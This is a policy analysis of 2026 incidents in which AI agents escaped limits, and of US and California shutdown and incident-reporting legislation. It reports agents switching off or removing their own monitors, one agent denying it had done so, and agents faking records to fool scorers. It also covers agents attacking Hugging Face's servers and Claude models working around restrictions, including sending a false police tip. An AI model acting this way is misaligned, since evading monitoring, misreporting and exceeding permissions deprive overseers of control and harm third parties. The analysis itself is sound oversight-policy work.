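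The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off the security alerts while repairing a testing system. On 6 October an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not done so. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

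In the first case, the agent may have read an instruction too literally. If the alerts went out through the chat app, an agent told not to post there could have thought it was obeying by switching them off, though a careful employee would have asked first. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, emphasises this kind of self-persuasion. The failure at Hugging Face was different, because many agents there recognised that they lacked permission and carried on.

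The false denial is harder to excuse. The agent may have been trying to hide what it had done, or it may have given a wrong account of a long job. Models do misreport their own actions, as one did in Palisade's tests. The effect on the programmer was the same either way, since an accurate answer would have led to an immediate repair.

OpenAI has said that the behaviour could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). It has not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring, and admits it does not yet have a satisfying explanation. OpenAI did not count the two cases among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). That ranking makes sense if it measures damage, but as evidence about control these cases are more troubling than the Medicare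 breach, because they weakened the monitoring needed to detect later incidents.

OpenAI already knew that over-persistence was a problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, describes failures in another model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused staff access to that model, then restored limited access after adding monitoring that tracked whole runs. The October cases suggest that such monitoring also needs protection from the agents it tracks.

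### Similar behaviour in Claude

OpenAI's training methods cannot fully explain these incidents, because other companies' models have done similar things. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Meta has also disclosed that one of its models reached a real organisation during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

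In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the site had marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The same model had a perfect score on Anthropic's blackmail test, so regulators should not take such a score as reassurance about how a model will treat real organisations.

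Anthropic's cases were smaller than the Hugging Face attack and involved no comparable group of cooperating agents. As in OpenAI's cases, the agent met an obstacle and looked for a way around it when it could have stopped and reported that it could not go on. None of the cases Anthropic disclosed is known to have involved an attempt to avoid shutdown.

### Whether motive should decide the label

Some observers were sure that OpenAI had lost control. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) states that the agents "escaped its control", and Bengio has cited such incidents as a preview of worse. One of the outside investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", but says only that today's models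 "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". It does not say that the July incident was one.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly mundane. This is the more convincing of its two criticisms, because stronger sandboxes would not have changed how readily the agents joined an attack that many of them had recognised as unauthorised. The critique also objects that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning. That is true of the report, but the accompanying blog post quotes the agents at length, including some that debated whether they were doing wrong.

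OpenAI's best counter-evidence comes from a later experiment in which it gave the models the same instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. This is a good reason not to expect the same conduct from ChatGPT, but it is less reassuring for large fleets of agents. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and one agent had been enough to find the credentials that the others used.

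None of the definitions of loss of control set out at the start depends on what the system wanted, so a survival motive would not change how the July attack is classified. The attack probably does not meet the *International AI Safety Report* definition but fits the UN panel's, since nobody was directing or restraining the agents for several days. It would count as a Deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale unless the damage was very large.

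Motive does matter for choosing a remedy and predicting what comes next. If agents break restrictions because training has rewarded them for finishing tasks, developers can reward them for stopping and remove the impossible tasks. If the October agents were evading their monitor for its own sake, the same training might do little, and punishing them whenever they got caught might teach them to hide better. OpenAI does not yet know which explanation is right, so a public body that made its powers depend on the answer would have to wait for research that OpenAI has not finished.

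It makes more sense to apply the label based on what the system did and whether people could stop it, and to investigate the motive afterwards. Lawmakers also face this choice. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would make interference with shutdown a ground for intervention, while Britain has refused to create an emergency shutdown power. Tucker and colleagues' objection also applies here, because arguments about what the agents wanted can distract from what OpenAI did not do. The company already had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

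### Two pauses and a central halt system

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began to require monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. According to eWeek, this adds 20% to computing costs during development. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also adding rewards for models that recognise a broken task and stop, which is close to the remedy that Palisade's explanation implies.

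These measures did not prevent another breach. A research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

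Removing the live connection is the simplest of these changes and perhaps the most useful, since it does not depend on a model's good behaviour. However, some training tasks need the web. The change also does not address agents working inside the company, and the two monitoring failures came two and five days after the pause ended.

Thirty-five seconds is fast compared with the 13 hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face, but it is counted from the order to stop, and in July OpenAI was slow to give that order. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access on 26 May and the alert on 19 July that led OpenAI to stop the tests. On 27 June the staff on call knew about the message board and could have ended the run. A halt button would not have helped them, because they saw no need to stop. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly, because it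 makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

Stopping a model's output also does not undo what it has already done. The July agents had left working software on Hugging Face's servers and forged administrator accounts on OpenAI's, and responders had to find and remove these separately. The agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Anyone inspecting the new halt system should ask whether it runs on machines that agents cannot reach, and whether OpenAI has tested it against agents with that level of access.

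### The four questions, incident by incident

| | Clear shutdown instruction? | Interference with stopping or watching? | Outside a test built to provoke it? | Could people stop it, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | None during the attack | Some agents faked parts of their own records | Partly | Yes, but OpenAI took 11 days to notice after the agents regained internet access |
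| Medicare portal | None reported | None reported | Yes | Notice to the government took 84 days |
| Weakened monitoring | None reported | Yes, in both cases | Yes | No sign that they could not, but with fewer warnings |
| Claude on real websites | None reported | Restrictions, but no known interference with shutdown | Partly | Yes, though the police tip took two months to detect and report |

The first column shows why none of these incidents can be evidence that an agent disobeyed a shutdown instruction. The agents did exceed other limits, including some they had understood.

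Sources appear to disagree about the Hugging Face entry in the second column. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records, about 7% of those they read, in which an agent had made the log show a false result. All were small trials, and the reasoning the investigators saw was about deceiving the automatic scorer, never a human. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors receive. That is hard to reconcile with the altered records, which the investigators believed were the kind a scorer would have used. Until someone explains the discrepancy, public bodies should not treat an agent's own log as proof of what it did.

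ExploitGym was a test designed to provoke hacking, but not escape, and the agents reached the servers of a real company that had not agreed to take part. The July attack is therefore much stronger evidence than Kyle's inbox, though the reduced safeguards and impossible tasks limit what we can infer from it about agents in ordinary use. Those limits do not apply to the October coding jobs.

People stopped the July agents, and no agent is known to have resisted, but the shutdown took longer than the first announcements suggested. OpenAI ended the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert on 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down every job using that family of models. Six days later it found one more version still running. The company had lost track of what it was operating; no model had hidden the version. OpenAI could not have fully obeyed a shutdown order that week.

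## The AI Kill Switch Act: a US bill that makes interference with shutdown a ground for intervention

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working means of shutting down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Interference with a shutdown instruction would justify an order even if nobody was harmed. But the bill excludes anything that happens in testing, where researchers have found nearly all the known cases of shutdown resistance, and it may not cover models that companies have built but not released.

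### Which companies and which systems

The bill applies only to companies that operate a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one, offer that technology to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. The bill excludes systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a lawyer at Reed Smith says that few companies will reach the revenue threshold, but that the bill is aimed at both model developers and the first layer of businesses that build on their models.

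An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, regardless of what the developer paid. Whether a system is covered can therefore change as prices change. A model that took 40 million chip-hours to develop is valued at $120 million when an hour costs $3, but at $80 million if the price falls to $2. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could correct for this, because the bill requires it to revise both definitions every year through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

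According to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, since people can change them however they like after downloading them. The bill's text does not exempt these models. A developer that released a model's weights and also earned $500 million by hosting the model would seem to meet all three conditions, though it could switch off only its own service and not other people's copies.

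### What the companies would have to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to issue rules requiring each company to be able to do four things:

- stop a system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS has identified as risky
- shut the system down altogether.

The rules would also require a company to report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so a company that monitors its agents badly would have longer to report. The bill does not require the company to tell the victim. A confidential report to DHS would not have addressed Australia's main complaint about the Medicare breach, which was that it heard 84 days late.

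When writing the rules, DHS must consider milder measures for cases where there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. A company might slow the system down, give it less computing power, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' press release, says the bill would "establish" this graduated framework, but the bill's text only requires DHS to consider it.

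More seriously, the bill does not say that a system must be unable to tamper with its shutdown switch, that the company must rehearse using the switch, or how quickly it must work. The bill requires only a "technical capability" to shut the system down. Palisade's models could disable a shutdown because they had access to the script, and the same was true of the robot dog's button. DHS would publish shutdown standards, but these would be voluntary. It could put firmer requirements in its binding rules, and the first should be that the agent cannot access the switch.

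### What counts as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of "covered incident". One is "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a covered system. Another is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. A third is when the system conceals its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The last is a "loss-of-control scenario".

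Only the second requires any harm. This makes sense for a warning system, because an agent that disables its off switch has removed the means of limiting what it does next. The interference clause also applies without anyone having to establish a motive. It does not require the interference to come from the AI system, so an employee who sabotaged the switch would trigger it too.

The clause is much less clear about what "shut down" means. The bill refers to shutting down "a covered technology", which could mean withdrawing a model that serves millions of people or ending one agent's process. If it means only the whole model, an agent that stops its own process from being ended may not count. If it includes each running copy, a company that shuts down thousands of agents a day could have to send DHS a great many reports, even if interference were as rare as Grok 4's was under Palisade's strictest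 wording. The bill also doesn't specify whether an agent that merely continues its task has "interfered" with the instruction.

A loss-of-control scenario arises when a covered system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples:

- acting against instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting
- changing operating rules or safety restrictions without permission
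- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

This definition is broader than any in the first section, even the UN panel's. Under the bill, an agent could be in a loss-of-control scenario while its operator was still able to switch it off. The agent that kept emptying the wrong folder for forty seconds would probably fall outside the definition, because it was making a mistake about a goal its user had set and little was at stake. If the folder held a hospital's only patient records, the first example would arguably apply.

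The word "goal" is likely to cause disputes. OpenAI and the outside investigators both studied the July agents' messages but gave different weight to the agents' motives. A company that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could say that its agent had pursued the assigned goal by bad means.

### The definitions applied to four cases

The table assumes that the models involved meet the bill's thresholds.

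| Case | Conduct that might qualify | Outside testing? | Covered incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's shutdown tests | Models disabled a shutdown script | No | No |
| Anthropic's blackmail test | Models threatened the person planning to wipe them | No | No |
| OpenAI's July escape | Agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack | Disputed | Unclear |
| OpenAI's October monitoring cases | Agents switched off or removed monitoring | Yes | Probably |

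Palisade's results would be exempt no matter how often a model interfered with shutdown. This exemption is sensible because a developer that had to report every failure it provoked, and risked a shutdown order each time, would have a strong incentive to stop looking for failures. Reports on every failure in Palisade's trials would also have made any real emergency hard to notice. Test results could still count as evidence of a "credible risk" if DHS adopted the graduated framework.

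The blackmail test is exempt for the same reason, but the same conduct in a real office might well qualify. Nobody told the model to shut down, but the bill doesn't require the instruction to be addressed to the AI system. If an executive had ordered the wipe and an agent had used a threat to get the order cancelled, the agent would have interfered with a lawful instruction. DHS might never hear of it, because only the company that sells the technology must report, and a blackmailed customer would have no duty to tell anyone.

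The October cases fit best. Both happened during routine coding, and switching off a monitor hides what the agent does next, which comes close to the bill's wording on concealment. OpenAI could reply that concealment implies an intention to hide, and that one of the agents may have misread an instruction. It could add that both agents were doing their assigned jobs, so neither had an unintended goal. This second reply is weak because the bill names subverting a monitor as an example of loss of control, and that example would mean little if working on an assigned task were an excuse.

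If OpenAI had noticed each case on the day it happened, its reports would have been due by 18 and 21 October. It made both cases public on 20 October, so the deadline would have changed little. DHS's power to issue orders would have changed more, because the department could have considered restricting two models over two coding jobs that did no reported damage.

### An escape that began inside a test

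No one sent the agents a shutdown instruction during the July attack. The attack caused no deaths, so it would reach the harm threshold only if it caused $100 million in damage. The most plausible ground for intervention is therefore loss of control, which applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skills, but ended on another company's servers.

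OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The exemption covers red-teaming and "other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment that the agents have left is hard to call controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a test that doesn't count as red-teaming may still qualify.

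The exemption is better read as depending on where the conduct took place. Hugging Face had not agreed to be tested, and commands run on its servers were outside any test by ordinary standards. A company should not be able to extend its exemption to a third party's computers by losing control of an experiment. But a company facing a fine would certainly contest this reading, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to the problem by mentioning the exemption alongside the fact that the breach began inside a test.

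The sponsors say that the bill addresses the July incident, and Lieu's August article, *AI is already too powerful* (2026), opens with an account of it. But the version of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and eight days before OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. The drafters are therefore very unlikely to have had this case in mind when they wrote the exemption. One added sentence could fix the exemption by ending it once a system acts on computers or people outside the test without consent.

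### Models that nobody can buy

About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The bill defines a covered system only by the computing power used to make it, so a research model above the threshold qualifies. But a covered company must make "such technology" available to others and earn its $500 million from it, so whether the bill would cover an unreleased model depends on what "such technology" means.

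If "such technology" means each model separately, a company has no duties over a model it does not sell. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as limited to systems offered to third parties, and the sponsors' press release refers to "deployed" models. If the phrase means the company's covered technology as a whole, the law would cover OpenAI because of its commercial models, and its duties would extend to the research model too.

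Under the narrow reading, the developer of a model launched in January 2027 would have no duties over it until January 2028, because the model would have earned nothing in 2026. By then, a successor might have replaced it. Even if DHS had found a way around this delay, in July it could have ordered OpenAI to shut down GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were using and which ran about 5% of the agents, but not the model that ran the rest.

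On the wide reading, the bill might have helped before the attack. The agents reached the internet during training in May, and a team at OpenAI noticed by the end of the month. The exemption for testing would not obviously apply, because this happened during training. If the unauthorised access counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have owed DHS a report by 15 June, nearly four weeks before its agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. This assumes the team would have recognised the incident as reportable, yet it did not make the significance of what it had seen clear even to OpenAI's own leaders. The chance of such an early warning is still the best argument for stating plainly that the bill covers unreleased models. DHS could do that in its annual revision of the definitions, but Congress would leave less room for a lawsuit by doing so itself.

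### From a finding to a court

A shutdown order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary finds that a covered incident has occurred. The bill sets no standard of proof and requires no hearing beforehand.
2. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither has a veto.
3. The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This could mean anything from suspending one account to shutting down the system.
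4. The company preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns users as far as practicable and confirms that it has carried out the order. DHS then verifies this, by inspection if necessary, and reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile.
6. The Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary does nothing, the request fails.
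7. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, provided it files within 60 days of the order.

Preserving the weights makes a shutdown under the bill reversible and lets investigators study the model afterwards. But the bill does not specify when an order expires or what a company must show to have it lifted. A company that fixed the fault in a day could wait much longer for permission to restart.

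A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If it did so while using all 48 hours to petition, and the Secretary took all five days to decide, the fines could reach $140 million over seven days. Because the bill counts each day on which a violation occurs, the same period would span eight calendar days if the order were issued at noon, and the maximum would be $160 million. A company that defied the order for the full 60 days before going to court would risk $1.2 billion. DHS could impose these fines only after notice and a hearing, and would have to take the company's good faith into account. Other violations, such as a late report, carry fines of up to $2 million a day.

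The maximum fine of $20 million is more than 14 times what a company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns from the technology in a day. The fine is a weaker deterrent for the biggest developers. A company earning $7.3 billion a year makes $20 million a day, the same as the maximum fine. One earning $20 billion a year would lose about $55 million for each day of a complete shutdown, so it might lose less money by defying a shutdown order than by obeying it. Under another provision, the Attorney General can take such a company to court, which is probably the stronger threat.

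A further clause excuses a trivial violation or a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. In July OpenAI reported that it had shut down every job using the models involved, then found one version still running six days later. Under an order, those six days could have cost the company $120 million, unless losing track of a model counts as a technical defect, which the bill does not specify. Emergency orders should not have a grace period, though one is reasonable for paperwork.

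### The case for a dedicated power

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in the sponsors' press release that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. The release also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured requiring companies to have this ability. That is strong support for the requirement, but it does not measure how many voters would trust DHS to decide when a company must shut down a model.

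Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that shutdown systems are like the brakes that let cars go fast, and he expects developers with reliable systems to win customers in riskier markets. If so, developers have a commercial reason to build these systems even without the bill, which would matter most for a company that saw no such advantage. The bill would place only a light burden on development. It requires no test or licence before release, and Lieu told CNBC that it would not slow down how companies build their models.

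The most persuasive argument is that the US government already shuts down AI models, using laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

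The bill would improve on that by listing grounds for intervention, requiring a report to Congress and providing a route to court. But it would leave the older power in place, so a government that disliked the new conditions could keep using export controls, and might have to where the bill's grounds are not met. Anthropic said the June order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A model that people have tricked has not necessarily interfered with a shutdown, hidden anything or adopted a goal of its own. The sponsors cite the June and July cases as problems that the bill addresses, but its present wording probably doesn't cover the June case, and it is doubtful that it covers the July one.

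### Who decides, what goes off, and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would activate them, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified. The bill answers the question of who most fully and the question of when least well.

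The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether to issue an order after consulting two other officials who serve the same president, and only the Secretary must consider a company's first appeal. This process is fast, which matters in an emergency, but it offers little protection against an order made for political reasons. Foreign users have no say, though an order could cut off a service they depend on. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that other governments were already wary of Washington's control over American models, and that the Secretary of State had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch". Requiring an independent technical panel to confirm the finding within a few days would not delay the response, since the order could take effect at once and lapse if the panel disagreed.

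The scope of an order could vary enormously. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes narrow interventions, such as disconnecting one chip, from broad ones, such as disconnecting a data centre. It advises officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will stop the incident and to establish who controls that measure. In July, ending the ExploitGym runs would have stopped most of the activity without affecting any customers. The bill allows DHS to issue a narrow order like this but does not require it to look for a narrow option.

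Sometimes the developer does not control the machines that need to be shut down. The July agents left working software on Hugging Face's servers, where OpenAI could not simply turn it off. The bill gives DHS no power to direct the owner of such machines unless that owner is also a covered company. Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals in general concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

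The timing is the weakest part, because DHS can issue an order only after finding that an incident "has occurred", even if it has evidence of a coming catastrophe. One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the bill as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The emergency power is narrower than that because it requires an incident, but it also covers incidents that are not catastrophic or are already over. Congress could fix both faults by allowing temporary restrictions on evidence of imminent serious harm, and by reserving full shutdown for when milder measures have failed or would clearly fail.

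### The cost to everyone else

A shutdown would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that it could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. A hospital group might use a model to sort urgent referrals, for example. If an agent running on the same model at an unrelated company disables its monitor and DHS orders the whole model shut down, the hospitals may lose the sorting system with almost no notice. The harm to patients could easily exceed any harm the agent had caused.

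The bill does little about this problem. DHS must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on shutdown capability. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary has no explicit duty to weigh its effects on users before making it. The company must tell users how the order might affect them, but they learn of it only after the Secretary has made it. Moving them to an earlier version of the system would reduce the disruption, provided that version did not have the same fault. Lawmakers should require the Secretary to weigh the harm of stopping a system against the harm of letting it run, and public services should arrange a fallback without waiting for lawmakers to act.

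Other critics think the switch itself is dangerous. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s US government scheme for encrypted phones in which officials would have held copies of the keys. The comparison goes too far, because the bill leaves the switch with the company and gives the government no direct access to it. But a single control that can halt a widely used model would attract hackers, and the bill sets no security standard for it.

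In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen trace the idea to science fiction, such as a rogue AI that attacks the power grid after changing the passwords on its own servers. The October cases were far more ordinary, but they would probably still have met the bill's definitions. If an AI system did lock out its operators, as in that scenario, ordering them to shut it down would achieve nothing, and a fine of $20 million a day would punish a company for failing to do something it could not do.

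### Where the bill stands

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill may have better prospects in the next Congress. Democrats will control the House from January, and on 18 November they elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber. Reintroducing the bill would also let its sponsors rewrite the testing exemption in light of the July attack.

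## California's reporting law and the rival US federal proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act is still in committee, but California already has a law that requires developers to report some losses of control. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments whether or not anything has gone wrong, but they mostly have to report incidents only after someone has been hurt. Newer California and federal proposals would let officials act sooner, but they differ on how much warning is enough.

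### What counts as an incident under SB 53

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Their developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or copies out a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
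- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, help with making a weapon of mass destruction, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Property includes data, but a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

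The statute does not define loss of control. An injury as minor as one person's broken wrist is enough to require a report. If no one is injured, the threshold is very high. An agent that escaped its operator and destroyed $900 million worth of records would not trigger a report unless it had also deceived its developer.

Deception is the only ground that requires no harm, and its conditions are narrow. The model must deceive the developer, so lying to a customer is not enough. The law also gives no measure of "materially increased" risk. The closest known case is the OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor in October and then told a programmer it had not. OpenAI could argue that the agent lied only after removing the monitor, and that one coding job did not noticeably raise the risk of a catastrophe. The first argument is weak because the lie helped keep the monitor off, but the second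 might well succeed.

SB 53 exempts less testing than the AI Kill Switch Act would. SB 53's exemption covers only deception, and only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exemption probably wouldn't cover agents that faked their records there, though their deception would be reportable only if it showed increased catastrophic risk. If a model injured someone during a test, the developer would have to report it like any other injury.

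### Deadlines, penalties and what is known so far

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour deadline has a serious gap. It applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, so an imminent risk alone does not trigger it. If an agent had escaped its operator and was about to cut the power to a hospital ward, but nobody had been hurt yet, the deadline would not apply unless the agent had deceived its developer.

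The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, $1 million is about 18 hours' revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

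There is no official public count of the reports made so far. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised totals until 1 January 2027. The state should also be receiving confidential summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models, every three months by default. Safety staff have legal protection if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

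Most of what the public knows comes from the companies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the federal government about the incident. Based on this account, SB 53 would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive Anthropic.

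The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by demanding that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The demand covers far more than SB 53 does, but it is easier to drop than a statute.

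New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

### California's recommendations of 18 November

SB 53 gives no official the power to shut down a model. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration proposed such a power on 18 November 2026, in recommendations summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would need verified procedures for containing their models and switching them off if necessary, and would have to report more kinds of incident.

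Other recommendations would apply well before any emergency. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The recommendations are not law, and the legislature would have to turn them into a statute. They come from a report by a state agency, which consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

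Newsom has changed position on mandatory shutdown. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in the ability to shut their models down. He wrote in his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". A year later he signed SB 53, under which developers must report most kinds of incident only after someone has been hurt. The November recommendations are closer to what he wrote in 2024.

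The main weakness of the proposed power is its reliance on the word "emergency". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026), written for company risk officers, argues that the California and federal proposals wrongly assume somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe. It argues that a shutdown power needs a defined standard of evidence, a named decision-maker and a tested procedure. This advice is good because OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the agents in June but did not see an emergency.

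### The federal proposals

The SAFE AI Act would allow the earliest intervention. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Jacobs's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes a bill with incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Because the test is danger, officials would not have to wait for an injury.

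Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use would address the risk from models used only inside a company, which SB 53 barely covers. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim against OpenAI.

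The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the bill became law in March 2027, routine testing would not start until about September 2028. Until then, the Secretary could issue emergency orders, but without the evidence that routine testing is meant to provide.

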